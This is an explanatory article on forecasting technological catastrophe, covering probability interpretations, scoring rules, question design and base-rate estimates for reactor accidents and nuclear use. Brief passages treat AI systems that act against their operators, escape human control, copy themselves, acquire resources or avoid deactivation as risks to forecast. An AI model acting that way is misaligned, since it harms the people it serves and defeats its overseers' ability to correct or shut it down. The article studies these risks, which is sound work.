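# Forecasting the probability of technological catastrophe: methods, prediction markets and track records

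## What a probability of technological catastrophe means

Forecasting technological catastrophe means estimating the probability that a technology causes vast harm, for example through a reactor accident, a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an advanced AI system that people can no longer control. The practice draws on safety engineering, weather forecasting, intelligence analysis and philosophy, and people use the estimates mostly to decide which dangers to work on first. A common threshold for a catastrophe is the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Many estimates instead concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

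In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on such risks for AI experts and superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-run questions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, cite this spread as a reason governments should not use such estimates.

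If humanity survives to 2101, that outcome will be consistent with both the 3% and the 0.38% forecasts of extinction, since both groups thought survival much more likely. Extinction would not refute either forecast, because unlikely events sometimes happen. A single event can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%, so judging whether 3% is better than 0.38% requires some other standard.

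The numbers must also concern the same event. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an estimate needs a defined event, a deployment context, a time span, and a statement of the evidence and assumptions behind it. The tournament's figure was 3%, while Carlsmith, in a May 2022 note to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), put existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at more than 10% by 2070. His period is thirty years shorter, which makes the disagreement larger than the two figures suggest. However, his event is broader, because it includes permanent disempowerment even if everybody lives, and this reduces the disagreement.

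### Frequencies and bets

The simple version of the frequency interpretation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, defines the probability of an attribute as the proportion of cases in which it actually occurs within a reference class, the set of cases one has chosen to count. If 3 flights in every 10 million crash, the probability of a crash is 3 in 10 million. This definition suits airliners, and perhaps reactors, but not events that happen only once. A coin tossed once shows heads with a frequency of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and it applies to the twenty-first century, which also happens only once. Some frequentists instead use the proportion that an endless run of trials would show, but here that means imagining endless replays of the century, none of which anyone can observe.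 The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* notes that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so past event data cannot quantify their probability.

That leaves the betting reading, on which a probability measures somebody's degree of belief. Bruno de Finetti defined your probability for an event as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a contract that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The median AI expert's price for the extinction contract is 3p, or odds of about 32 to 1 against. The median superforecaster's is about 0.38p, or about 262 to 1 against.

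Prices of this kind have to be consistent with one another. Suppose someone prices a contract on "catastrophe from AI" at 2p, one on "catastrophe from a pandemic" at 2p, and one that pays on either at 3p, where at most one of the two can happen. A trader can sell them the two separate contracts for 4p and buy the combined one for 3p. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the trader keeps a penny. Such a set of trades is called a Dutch book, and a person whose prices obey the laws of probability is safe from it. Inconsistent probabilities are a real risk in this field, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, want to train forecasters specifically to avoid giving a set of outcomes a lower probability than its parts.

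Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win. A man in Britain made such a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999, with a promised payout of a million pounds. The usual way around this problem is to ask what price a person regards as fair for the bet, whether or not they would ever trade at it.

A deeper objection to the betting reading is that someone's prices can be perfectly coherent and still be out of touch with reality. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and they are right that the betting reading neither requires forecasters to show their reasons nor supplies any. But every decision is in a sense a bet, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey observed in the 1920s, so a government that declines to name a probability still acts as though it had one. Ramsey also suggested using frequencies to judge whether a degree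 of belief is reasonable. If you habitually judge yellow toadstools unwholesome, for example, the best confidence to have in that judgment is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome.

### From a yearly rate to a probability by 2100

Historical evidence usually comes as a rate, while the public question is usually "by when?". A hazard rate is the expected number of events per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Take a constant rate of λ per year and cut each year into n thin slices. The chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − λ/n, and the chance of getting through T years of them is (1 − λ/n)ⁿᵀ, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices shrink. The probability of at least one event is the remainder:

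P = 1 − exp(−λT)

At a constant risk of 0.1% a year over 75 years, λT is 0.075 and the formula P = 1 − e^(−λT) gives about 7.2%. Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years gives 7.5%, which is close. At 2% a year, multiplying gives 150%, which is impossible for a probability, while the formula gives 78%.

Rearranging the same equation as λ = −ln(1 − P)/T converts forecasts with different deadlines into annual rates that can be compared. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the AI experts' 3% is about 0.039% a year, or 1 in 2,600, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year. Carlsmith's 10% by 2070 is at least 0.22% a year, more than five times the experts' rate, but his forecast covers a broader event.

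These conversions assume that the annual rate is constant, which few forecasters of new technology believe. In an extreme example from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a forecaster is certain of a pandemic every year while present conditions last, expects none afterwards, and gives those conditions a 90% chance of ending each year. If the first year falls under present conditions, the expected number of pandemic years is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + ..., or about 1.11. That averages about 1% a year over a century, even though the forecaster's probability for the first year is 100%.

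### Keeping score

Judging whether a forecaster's probabilities are good requires many outcomes, not just one. A forecaster is calibrated when events they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time. *Proper Scoring Rules*, a page of statistics notes, illustrates this with snow forecasts. A calibrated forecaster who gives 10% to each of 200 events should see about 20 of them occur.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it snows every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling snowy days from dry ones. A second forecaster who says 80% before every snowy day and 20% before every dry one is badly calibrated, because it always snows when they say 80% and never when they say 20%. Yet their forecasts are closer to the truth every day. The philosopher James Joyce raised an objection of this kind in 1998, as the Stanford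 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* records.

The Brier score catches the difference. It takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to end a quarrel among meteorologists that had already run for more than half a century. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The 50% forecaster scores 0.25 every day and the rival 0.04. (Karger and colleagues use a version that runs from 0 to 2, exactly double, which is worth knowing before comparing published scores.)

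The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. If you believe q and state p, your expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is p = q. But the penalty for misstating a probability can be very small near zero. If 3% is the correct belief, stating 0.38% adds only about 0.0007 to the expected score, which is why it takes so many questions to tell such forecasters apart.

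The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect score is zero, and more negative scores are worse. A forecast of 3% scores −0.03 if the event does not happen and −3.5 if it does. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is proper, but it treats tiny probabilities very differently. If the event occurs, forecasts of 0.38% and one in a million receive nearly identical Brier scores of 0.992 and 0.999998, but their logarithmic scores are −5.6 and −13.8. A forecaster who called the event impossible scores minus infinity, which no later score can offset. This penalty is the main reason Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic rule for existential risk. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that, of the two big public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus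 uses the logarithmic score.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that the infinite penalty pushes an unsure forecaster towards the top of their range. They have a point, though the effect comes more from averaging than from a bias in the rule. A forecaster torn equally between 1% and 0.01% does best under any proper rule by stating the mean, 0.505%, and when the candidates differ by orders of magnitude, the largest mostly determines the mean. Others would deliberately penalise underestimates of catastrophe more heavily, because missing one is so much worse than a false alarm. Karger and colleagues reject this and want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to weigh the stakes afterwards, because inflating forecasts, even for a good cause, makes forecasting less credible.

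### Why catastrophe is a hard case

Forecast scoring developed in weather forecasting, where the outcome is known the next morning. For technological catastrophes, there may be no past cases to learn from, and an empty record is weak evidence of safety. An event with a rate of 0.004 a year has about a two in three chance of not occurring in a given century. Some events could not appear in the record at all, because they would have left no one to keep it. Researchers call this effect the anthropic shadow.

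The size of a catastrophe is as hard to estimate as its frequency. Harms are heavy-tailed when a few enormous events can outweigh all the ordinary ones together. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes one study that assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks and another that assumed an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics. Events more than a hundred times some threshold are a hundred times rarer than events above the threshold under a power law with exponent 1, but about 10⁴³ times rarer under an exponential distribution with its mean at the threshold. Data on small events may not be enough to determine which distribution is right.

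Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance: the most important questions may take decades to resolve, and those that resolve quickly may have little to do with them. A forecast can also change the outcome, since an alarming estimate may prompt precautions that work and then look mistaken. Beard and colleagues handle this by assuming that people will go on reducing risk about as much as they do now, though they suspect that this assumption overstates future danger. Carl Sagan wrote that apocalyptic claims "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once", and if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it.

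Very low estimates have a weakness of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation yields the probability of catastrophe given that the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety report estimates the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted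 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An error in a middling estimate could equally mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion has very little room to fall. If the report's estimate were 3%, the same correction would be too small to change the rounded figure.

### The families of method

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards and sorted the methods behind them into four families. Analytical approaches use no evidence about particular hazards. The best known is the doomsday argument, which is based on our position in the sequence of all humans who will ever live. Its users have reached very different results, including a 20% chance that humanity won't survive the next century and a chance below 2.5% that it won't last another 5,100 years. Modelling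 approaches extrapolate from past events, trace the failures that could combine into an accident, or adapt large scientific models such as those of the climate. Subjective approaches ask people for their judgement, individually or in surveys; 45% of the sources relied on these at least in part, including every source on AI. Structured approaches also start from judgement, but weight it by past performance, refine it through rounds of discussion, or let people trade on their predictions. Beard and colleagues also informally rated ten methods on how well they use evidence (rigour), how well they handle uncertainty, how easily a small team can apply them, and how useful their results are for policy.

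| Family | Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Doomsday and similar arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Modelling | Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Modelling | Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Modelling | Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Modelling | Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
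| Subjective | Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Subjective | Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured | Weighted aggregation | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured | Enhanced solicitation (such as Delphi panels) | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured | Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method is best in every respect, and small research groups are least likely to have the resources for the methods that score highest. The review also predates the 2022 tournament, so its remark that no superforecasters had tackled human extinction is out of date.

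A forecaster with time to use every method would define the event and the deadline, then take a starting probability from the historical record. Where there is no record, Beard and colleagues allow even the doomsday argument a role, since evidence is so sparse that the estimate depends heavily on the starting figure. The forecaster would next model the steps to disaster, ask for the judgement of other forecasters who have seen both the starting figure and the model, and combine their answers using a rule. If the question will resolve soon enough for traders to care, the forecaster would also use a prediction market. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel had earlier proposed a similar process, in which one expert panel would receive the results of every method and make a final judgement. Beard and colleagues oppose using a single panel because they fear it would blend very different perspectives into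 one and introduce its own biases, and that the extra burden might put researchers off empirical work altogether. They would rather each team chose the method that fits its resources and purpose.

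## Writing a question that can be answered

A usable forecasting question specifies an event, a threshold of harm, a deadline and a judge who will rule on the outcome. Forecasters call the ruling the resolution and the rules for reaching it the resolution criteria. "Will AI cause a disaster?" lacks these details, so two people who agree completely about the future can still answer it differently if one is thinking of a stock-market crash and the other of human extinction. They could also disagree afterwards about whether the disaster had happened.

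### Rewriting the question

"Disaster" could mean lost money, lost freedom or lost lives. Deaths are the easiest to count, so a first rewrite might be "Will AI kill a large number of people?" The writer then has to list which causes count, such as somebody using an AI system as a weapon, a system failing while running a power grid, or a system acting against its operators. A forecaster who considers only the last will give a lower probability than one who considers all three. A question's terms can also include events people don't expect, as when a 2026 prediction-market contract on a nuclear detonation counted tests and accidents.

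A question about an event that kills "a large number" of people needs to give a figure. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, explained that the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the familiar threshold of a tenth of humanity dying within five years, or about 800 million people today. Roughly 60 million people die every year anyway, or nearly 4% of humanity over five years, so the question should count only deaths that the event causes. The five-year window also affects which events qualify. A famine that killed 1.5% of humanity every year for eight years would kill 12% in total but would not qualify, because it would kill only 7.5% in any five-year period.

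A deadline of 2100 leaves unclear whether to count a war that breaks out in 2099 but kills most of its victims in 2101. The simplest fix is to count only deaths up to the deadline.

Attributing a catastrophe to AI is harder. If a terrorist group used a chatbot to design a virus that killed a billion people, the result would be a pandemic, an act of terrorism and arguably an AI catastrophe. Assigning every disaster to its main cause would require two judges to agree on whether the chatbot or the terrorists mattered more. A but-for rule, borrowed from the law, is easier to apply. Under this rule, AI counts as a cause if the deaths would probably have stayed below the threshold without it. The virus counts if the group could not have made it without the chatbot. A nuclear war that starts because an AI early-warning system raises a false alarm also counts, even though nuclear weapons do the killing.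 A war that would have killed a billion people anyway doesn't count, even if it involves many autonomous drones.

Under this rule a single disaster can appear under several headings. If a forecaster gives 2% to an AI catastrophe, 3% to a pandemic and 1% to a disaster that is both, the chance of at least one is 4%, not 5%. The overlap may well be large. Karger mentions the worry that AI will increase biological risk. He also mentions the worry that a war between major powers would set off a rush to build more powerful AI, which would increase biological risk further.

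Nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot, so the question writer should name someone to judge it. A later project by the institute did this in a question about whether an independent body like METR, an organisation that tests AI models, would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. This is much easier to resolve than "Will AI escape human control?", but forecasters also have to predict whether such a body will run the test and publish the result.

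The finished question might read:

> By 31 December 2100, will an event involving an AI system have killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years? The event counts only if deaths would probably have stayed below 10% without the system's actions, advice or failure. Misuse, accidents and systems acting against their operators all count, even if the event also had other causes. Only deaths by the deadline count. The world's population is taken from the United Nations' last estimate before the event. Three judges appointed by a named scientific academy, or by its successor, will rule by majority within three years.

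Many forecasting questions become void if no one can resolve them. This rule would be a mistake for questions about catastrophe, because the worst catastrophes are the most likely to stop the judges from meeting.

Two strangers could now resolve most cases the same way, but the question covers less than the original did. If an AI system took permanent control of the world without killing anyone, the answer would be no. Another of the institute's questions was whether at least two superpowers would officially declare war and fight for at least a year by 2030. The answer would also be no if they fought for years without declaring war.

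Forecasters can imagine different things even when a question is carefully worded. The institute asked people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger how likely AI was to exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The worried group put the probability at 88% and the sceptics at 90%. Karger suspects they may still have disagreed about how much more capable such systems would be.

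### How the threshold changes the answer

The tournament counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a much looser standard, covering scenarios where "all or almost all humans are killed". If 99.9% of humanity died, many readers would say that almost all humans had been killed, but the 8 million survivors would be 1,600 times the tournament's limit. One team of forecasters pointed out that uncontacted tribes alone number about ten thousand people, twice the limit.

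According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any source by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The experts' estimate was therefore about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe, but six times theirs for extinction.

The threshold can even change which technology looks more dangerous. The median superforecaster thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

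Any threshold also excludes events nearly as severe as those it counts. Karger and colleagues describe a war in the 2030s that kills 600 million people, about ten times the toll of the Second World War, as one of the gloomiest scenarios for the century. That war would not count as a catastrophe, because its toll would be 200 million deaths below the threshold.

Forecasters who disagree sharply on one question can give much closer answers when the harm is defined more broadly and the deadline is later. In a Forecasting Research Institute project with worried and sceptical forecasters, the sceptics put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%, and the worried group's figure was roughly 20 percentage points higher. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40% when the period was a thousand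 years and the harm could be extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. Because the deadline and the definition changed together, we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. They do suggest that much of the dispute was about when AI would do serious harm, which a question with a single deadline would not have revealed.

### Percentages, odds and lists of causes

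The form of the answer can greatly affect a forecast, even when the event is clearly defined. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI, between those of the experts and the superforecasters. The institute then showed the same people the odds of some rare events and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The new medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million from AI.

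The first of those answers fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. The choice between these figures could determine whether a cost-benefit analysis justifies almost any precaution or almost none.

The second survey changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it did not cleanly test percentages against odds. One reader who commented on the announcement thought the format alone would lower the answers, because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, while another expected the examples to have the larger effect. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show the examples to some people who answer in percentages and withhold them from some who answer in odds.

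Some evidence already suggests that the examples influenced the answers. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest odds that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely", in which case the figure of 1 in 30 million reflects the list more than any judgement about AI. The same doubt applies to the original 2%. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

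Examples can also improve a forecast. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is one person's answer to one question, and sting deaths have a historical rate while extinction does not, but it shows that anchors don't always make estimates less accurate.

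No one had run the same comparison on the tournament's experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred. Until somebody runs the test, it makes sense to ask in both formats, offer examples on both sides of the plausible range, and publish both sets of answers.

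Listing the ways an event could happen tends to raise the total probability people assign to it, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. In *Support Theory*, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students to estimate the probability of different causes for a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. More than nine in ten American deaths are natural, so unpacking moved the first estimate towards the truth and the second away from it. A list can remind people of causes they had forgotten, but it can also make each cause seem more likely than it is.

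The superforecasters' answers in the tournament don't show this pattern. Their medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and natural causes other than disease add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. This check is rough, because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes, and the list is incomplete. Still, the total of a list and the answer to a single overall question are not interchangeable, so a question writer who wants to detect the effect should ask for both.

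### Yes-or-no questions and the size of the loss

All of these questions have yes-or-no answers, and some critics think this is the wrong form for catastrophes. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. He would lose money if his forecast came true, but the bet is consistent with the forecast because the likely rise would be small and the unlikely fall could be huge.

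Whether a yes-or-no question is good enough depends on how large losses usually are once they pass the threshold. Under a power law with exponent α, the chance that a loss exceeds x, given that it exceeds the threshold K, is (K/x)^α. If α is greater than 1, the average loss beyond the threshold is:

K + ∫ (K/x)^α dx (from K to infinity) = K × α/(α − 1)

When the tail exponent α is 3, the average event above the threshold is 1.5 times the threshold, and when α is 1.15, a value Taleb uses, it is 7.7 times. This ratio is the same for any threshold, so a "disaster" has no typical size. For thin-tailed quantities such as human height, the ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises, so someone over seven feet tall is probably only slightly taller than that. Taleb compares yes-or-no forecasts of a "collapse" to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill".

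His objection is weaker against questions about extinction. By his own mathematics, a yes-or-no question loses nothing if the harm is constant above the threshold, and the death toll can't rise once everyone is dead. The objection is much stronger against the tournament's catastrophe question, where a "yes" could mean 800 million deaths or ten times as many.

In 2022, Taleb and several co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" that pretends to measure extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasting was never meant to measure them. US intelligence agencies sponsored the original tournaments to improve short-run forecasts, and the organisers chose questions, such as whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013, where they put the probability between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether their methods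 help with extreme risks, and they see good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

They also argue that Taleb still needs probabilities. He would reserve extreme precaution for systemic, fat-tailed risks, but somebody has to decide how improbable a disaster scenario involving genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider must be before governments ignore it. Better forecasts would reduce false alarms without missing more real threats. In their illustration, which uses ordinary geopolitical questions, superforecasters who catch 84% of real threats raise false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, compared with 67% for regular forecasters who catch the same share.

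For an event such as a war between China and the United States, Tetlock and colleagues would ask forecasters for a full probability distribution over outcomes. Asking the same yes-or-no question at several thresholds is a practical approximation. Taleb argues that matching an open-ended loss exactly would take an infinite series of such bets, so the example below tests how well three thresholds work. Its two invented forecasters agree on the chance of an event that kills at least 8 million people, or 0.1% of humanity, but disagree about anything larger.

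| Deaths from the event | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 million | 5% | 5% |
| At least 80 million | 2% | 0.1% |
| At least 800 million | 1% | 0.001% |
| Lowest possible expected deaths | 9.0 million | 0.48 million |
| Highest possible expected deaths | 90 million | 4.8 million |

The lowest figure applies if every event kills only as many people as the highest threshold it passes. For forecaster A, that figure is 3% of 8 million, plus 1% of 80 million, plus 1% of 800 million. The highest figure applies if every event kills almost enough people to reach the next threshold, or all 8 billion people if it passes the last one.

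If the only question had been about 8 million deaths, A and B would have given the same forecast, and the number of deaths each expected could have been anywhere from 400,000 to 400 million. With three questions, the range shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10, and A's lowest figure is well above B's highest. So a few thresholds can describe the tail well enough to reveal a large disagreement. This works because a death toll has a ceiling, which here is only ten times the top threshold. Taleb says that researchers in practice treat the number of victims as if it had no ceiling, but doing so here would discard useful information. His objection does hold for financial damage, which has no such ceiling, so no finite set of thresholds can put an upper limit on the expected loss.

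The method's result also depends mostly on the answer that forecasters are least able to give. Almost nine-tenths of A's lowest figure comes from the 1% chance of at least 800 million deaths. If A had said 0.1% instead, that figure would fall from 9.0 million to about 2.6 million. In the institute's public survey, just changing the format and adding a few examples shifted people's answers by far more than a factor of ten.

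## Estimating rare events from the historical record

The simplest estimate for an accident that has already happened several times is a base rate, which is the number of accidents divided by the exposure to them. For nuclear power, the usual unit of exposure is the reactor-year, or one reactor operating for one year.

### Reactor accidents

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four accidents in which the core of a commercial power reactor melted: Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. By the end of 2011 the world's reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years, so the rate was about one accident per 3,700 reactor-years.

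Luck could easily have made the count two or seven instead of four. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, and μ is the number to expect over the whole period, the probability of exactly k accidents follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

Rose and Sweeting find the values of μ, the expected number of accidents, at which the observed count of four would be improbably high or low. The chance of four or more accidents is only 2.5% if μ is 1.09, and the chance of four or fewer is only 2.5% if μ is 10.24. Dividing both values by the number of reactor-years gives a 95% confidence interval from 1 accident in 13,548 reactor-years to 1 in 1,442, a ninefold range.

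The industry's experience has since grown to around 20,000 reactor-years, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. GRS, a German reactor-safety organisation, counts 415 operating reactors. If four is still the right count of core melts, the rate is now 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one core melt in the next ten years is 1 − exp(−4,150/5,000), or 56%. The same interval for μ gives a range of 20% to 88%.

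Sources disagree on which nuclear reactor accidents to count. Rose and Sweeting list four: Dumfries, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) leaves out Dumfries but adds two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. A briefing by Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers counts just three accidents, including the 1957 fire at Windscale, a military reactor that Rose and Sweeting exclude. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts any event that damaged a core, and *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear risk, has the longest list.

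| Source | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMechE | 3 | 14,000 | 1 in 4,600 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |

The highest rate is about 3.5 times the lowest. Part of the disagreement is about how to count Fukushima, where three reactors melted down after one tsunami. Raju counts three accidents because all three reactors contribute to the reactor-years, while Rose and Sweeting count one because the meltdowns had a single cause. Raju's count is better for predicting how many reactors will be lost, while a single count is better for predicting how many disasters there will be and suits the Poisson formula, which assumes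 that accidents are independent.

Less severe nuclear accidents are much more common. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) uses the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7. The historical frequencies imply a 14% chance of a level 7 accident somewhere in the world over five years (one every 33 years on average) and a 67% chance of one at level 4 or above (one every four and a half years). In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) counted accidents that cost at least $20 million and found about 0.003 per reactor-year, or just over one a year worldwide.

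All these averages assume that a reactor in 1965 was as safe as one today. Rose and Sweeting found that the rate of all known incidents and accidents fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. Wheatley and colleagues found that the rate fell from the 1970s onward, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl, and expect it to stay roughly level from now on. An average over the whole record therefore probably overstates the present risk.

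Using only recent data leaves very few accidents to count. From 1990 to 2011, roughly 430 reactors ran for 22 years, or about 9,500 reactor-years, with one core-melt accident on Rose and Sweeting's list. With a single event, the 95% interval for the accident rate runs from about 1 in 375,000 to 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year, a more than 200-fold range. The 1990 start date is also suspect because it excludes Chernobyl by only four years.

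### When nothing has happened

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Dividing zero events by 81 years gives a rate of zero, which can't be right unless nuclear war is impossible. Bayesian statistics avoids this result by starting with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each annual rate λ seemed before anyone looked at the record. It then multiplies the prior at each rate by the probability of 81 years without an event at that rate, which is e^(−81λ).

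The uniform prior, which Raju uses for reactors, treats all rates as equally plausible at the start. After T years with no events, the updated density for λ is T e^(−λT), and its mean is:

∫ λ T e^(−λT) dλ (from 0 to infinity) = 1/T

If k events occurred in T years, the mean estimate of the annual rate is (k + 1)/T, as though the record contained one extra event. For 81 years with no events, this is about 1.2% a year.

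What counts as "equally plausible", however, depends on the quantity measured. A prior that is uniform over annual rates is not uniform over the average gap between events, even though someone who knows nothing about one knows nothing about the other. The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a rule for choosing priors that leads to the same conclusions on either scale. For a Poisson rate λ, it gives a prior proportional to 1/√λ, which favours low rates. The posterior mean becomes (k + ½)/T, or about 0.6% a year for nuclear weapons.

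A third approach needs no prior. It finds the highest annual rate, λ, at which 81 years without an event would still have at least a 5% chance. Solving e^(−81λ) = 0.05 gives λ = 3.0/81, or 3.7% a year. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound is about three divided by the length of the record.

| Method | Annual rate | Chance of use within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior, mean rate | 0.6% | 6% |
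| Uniform prior, mean rate | 1.2% | 12% |
| Rule of three, upper bound | 3.7% | 31% |

Averaging the ten-year probability over all possible rates, instead of using the mean rate, lowers the first two figures slightly, to 5.7% and 11.0%. The 31% is the highest probability that the record does not rule out, so it is not a best guess.

The choice of prior doubles the estimate here, but it usually matters much less once a few events have occurred. With four reactor core melts in 14,766 reactor-years, for example, the Jeffreys prior gives 1 in 3,300 per reactor-year and the uniform prior 1 in 3,000.

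The starting date matters even more. A record that starts in August 1945 begins just after the only two nuclear attacks in history. Starting it a month earlier, with the first nuclear test, would add one war in which a country used nuclear weapons and triple the Jeffreys estimate to 1.9% a year. That war could be left out because only one country had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate, or included because a record that starts right after an event always makes the risk look lower than it should. With either starting date, the record would almost certainly look the same if the risk had doubled last year, so it can't be used to detect a recent change.

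### Near misses

When disasters are too rare to count, near misses may be common enough to count instead. The rate of disasters is the rate of near misses multiplied by the probability that a near miss becomes a disaster, but that probability is hard to estimate.

Suppose historians agree on 20 near misses since 1945 (an invented number), when a false alarm or a crisis could have led to a nuclear attack. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, the risk averages 0.25% a year, and if each had a 10% chance, it averages 2.5%. Since all 20 ended peacefully, the rule of three limits the chance per near miss to roughly 3/20, or 15%. Multiplying that by 20 near misses in 81 years gives 3.7% a year, the same bound as in the previous calculation. The number of near misses cancels out, so the bound would be the same with 5 or 500. A list of near misses therefore adds nothing to the estimate unless there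 is independent evidence of how close each one came.

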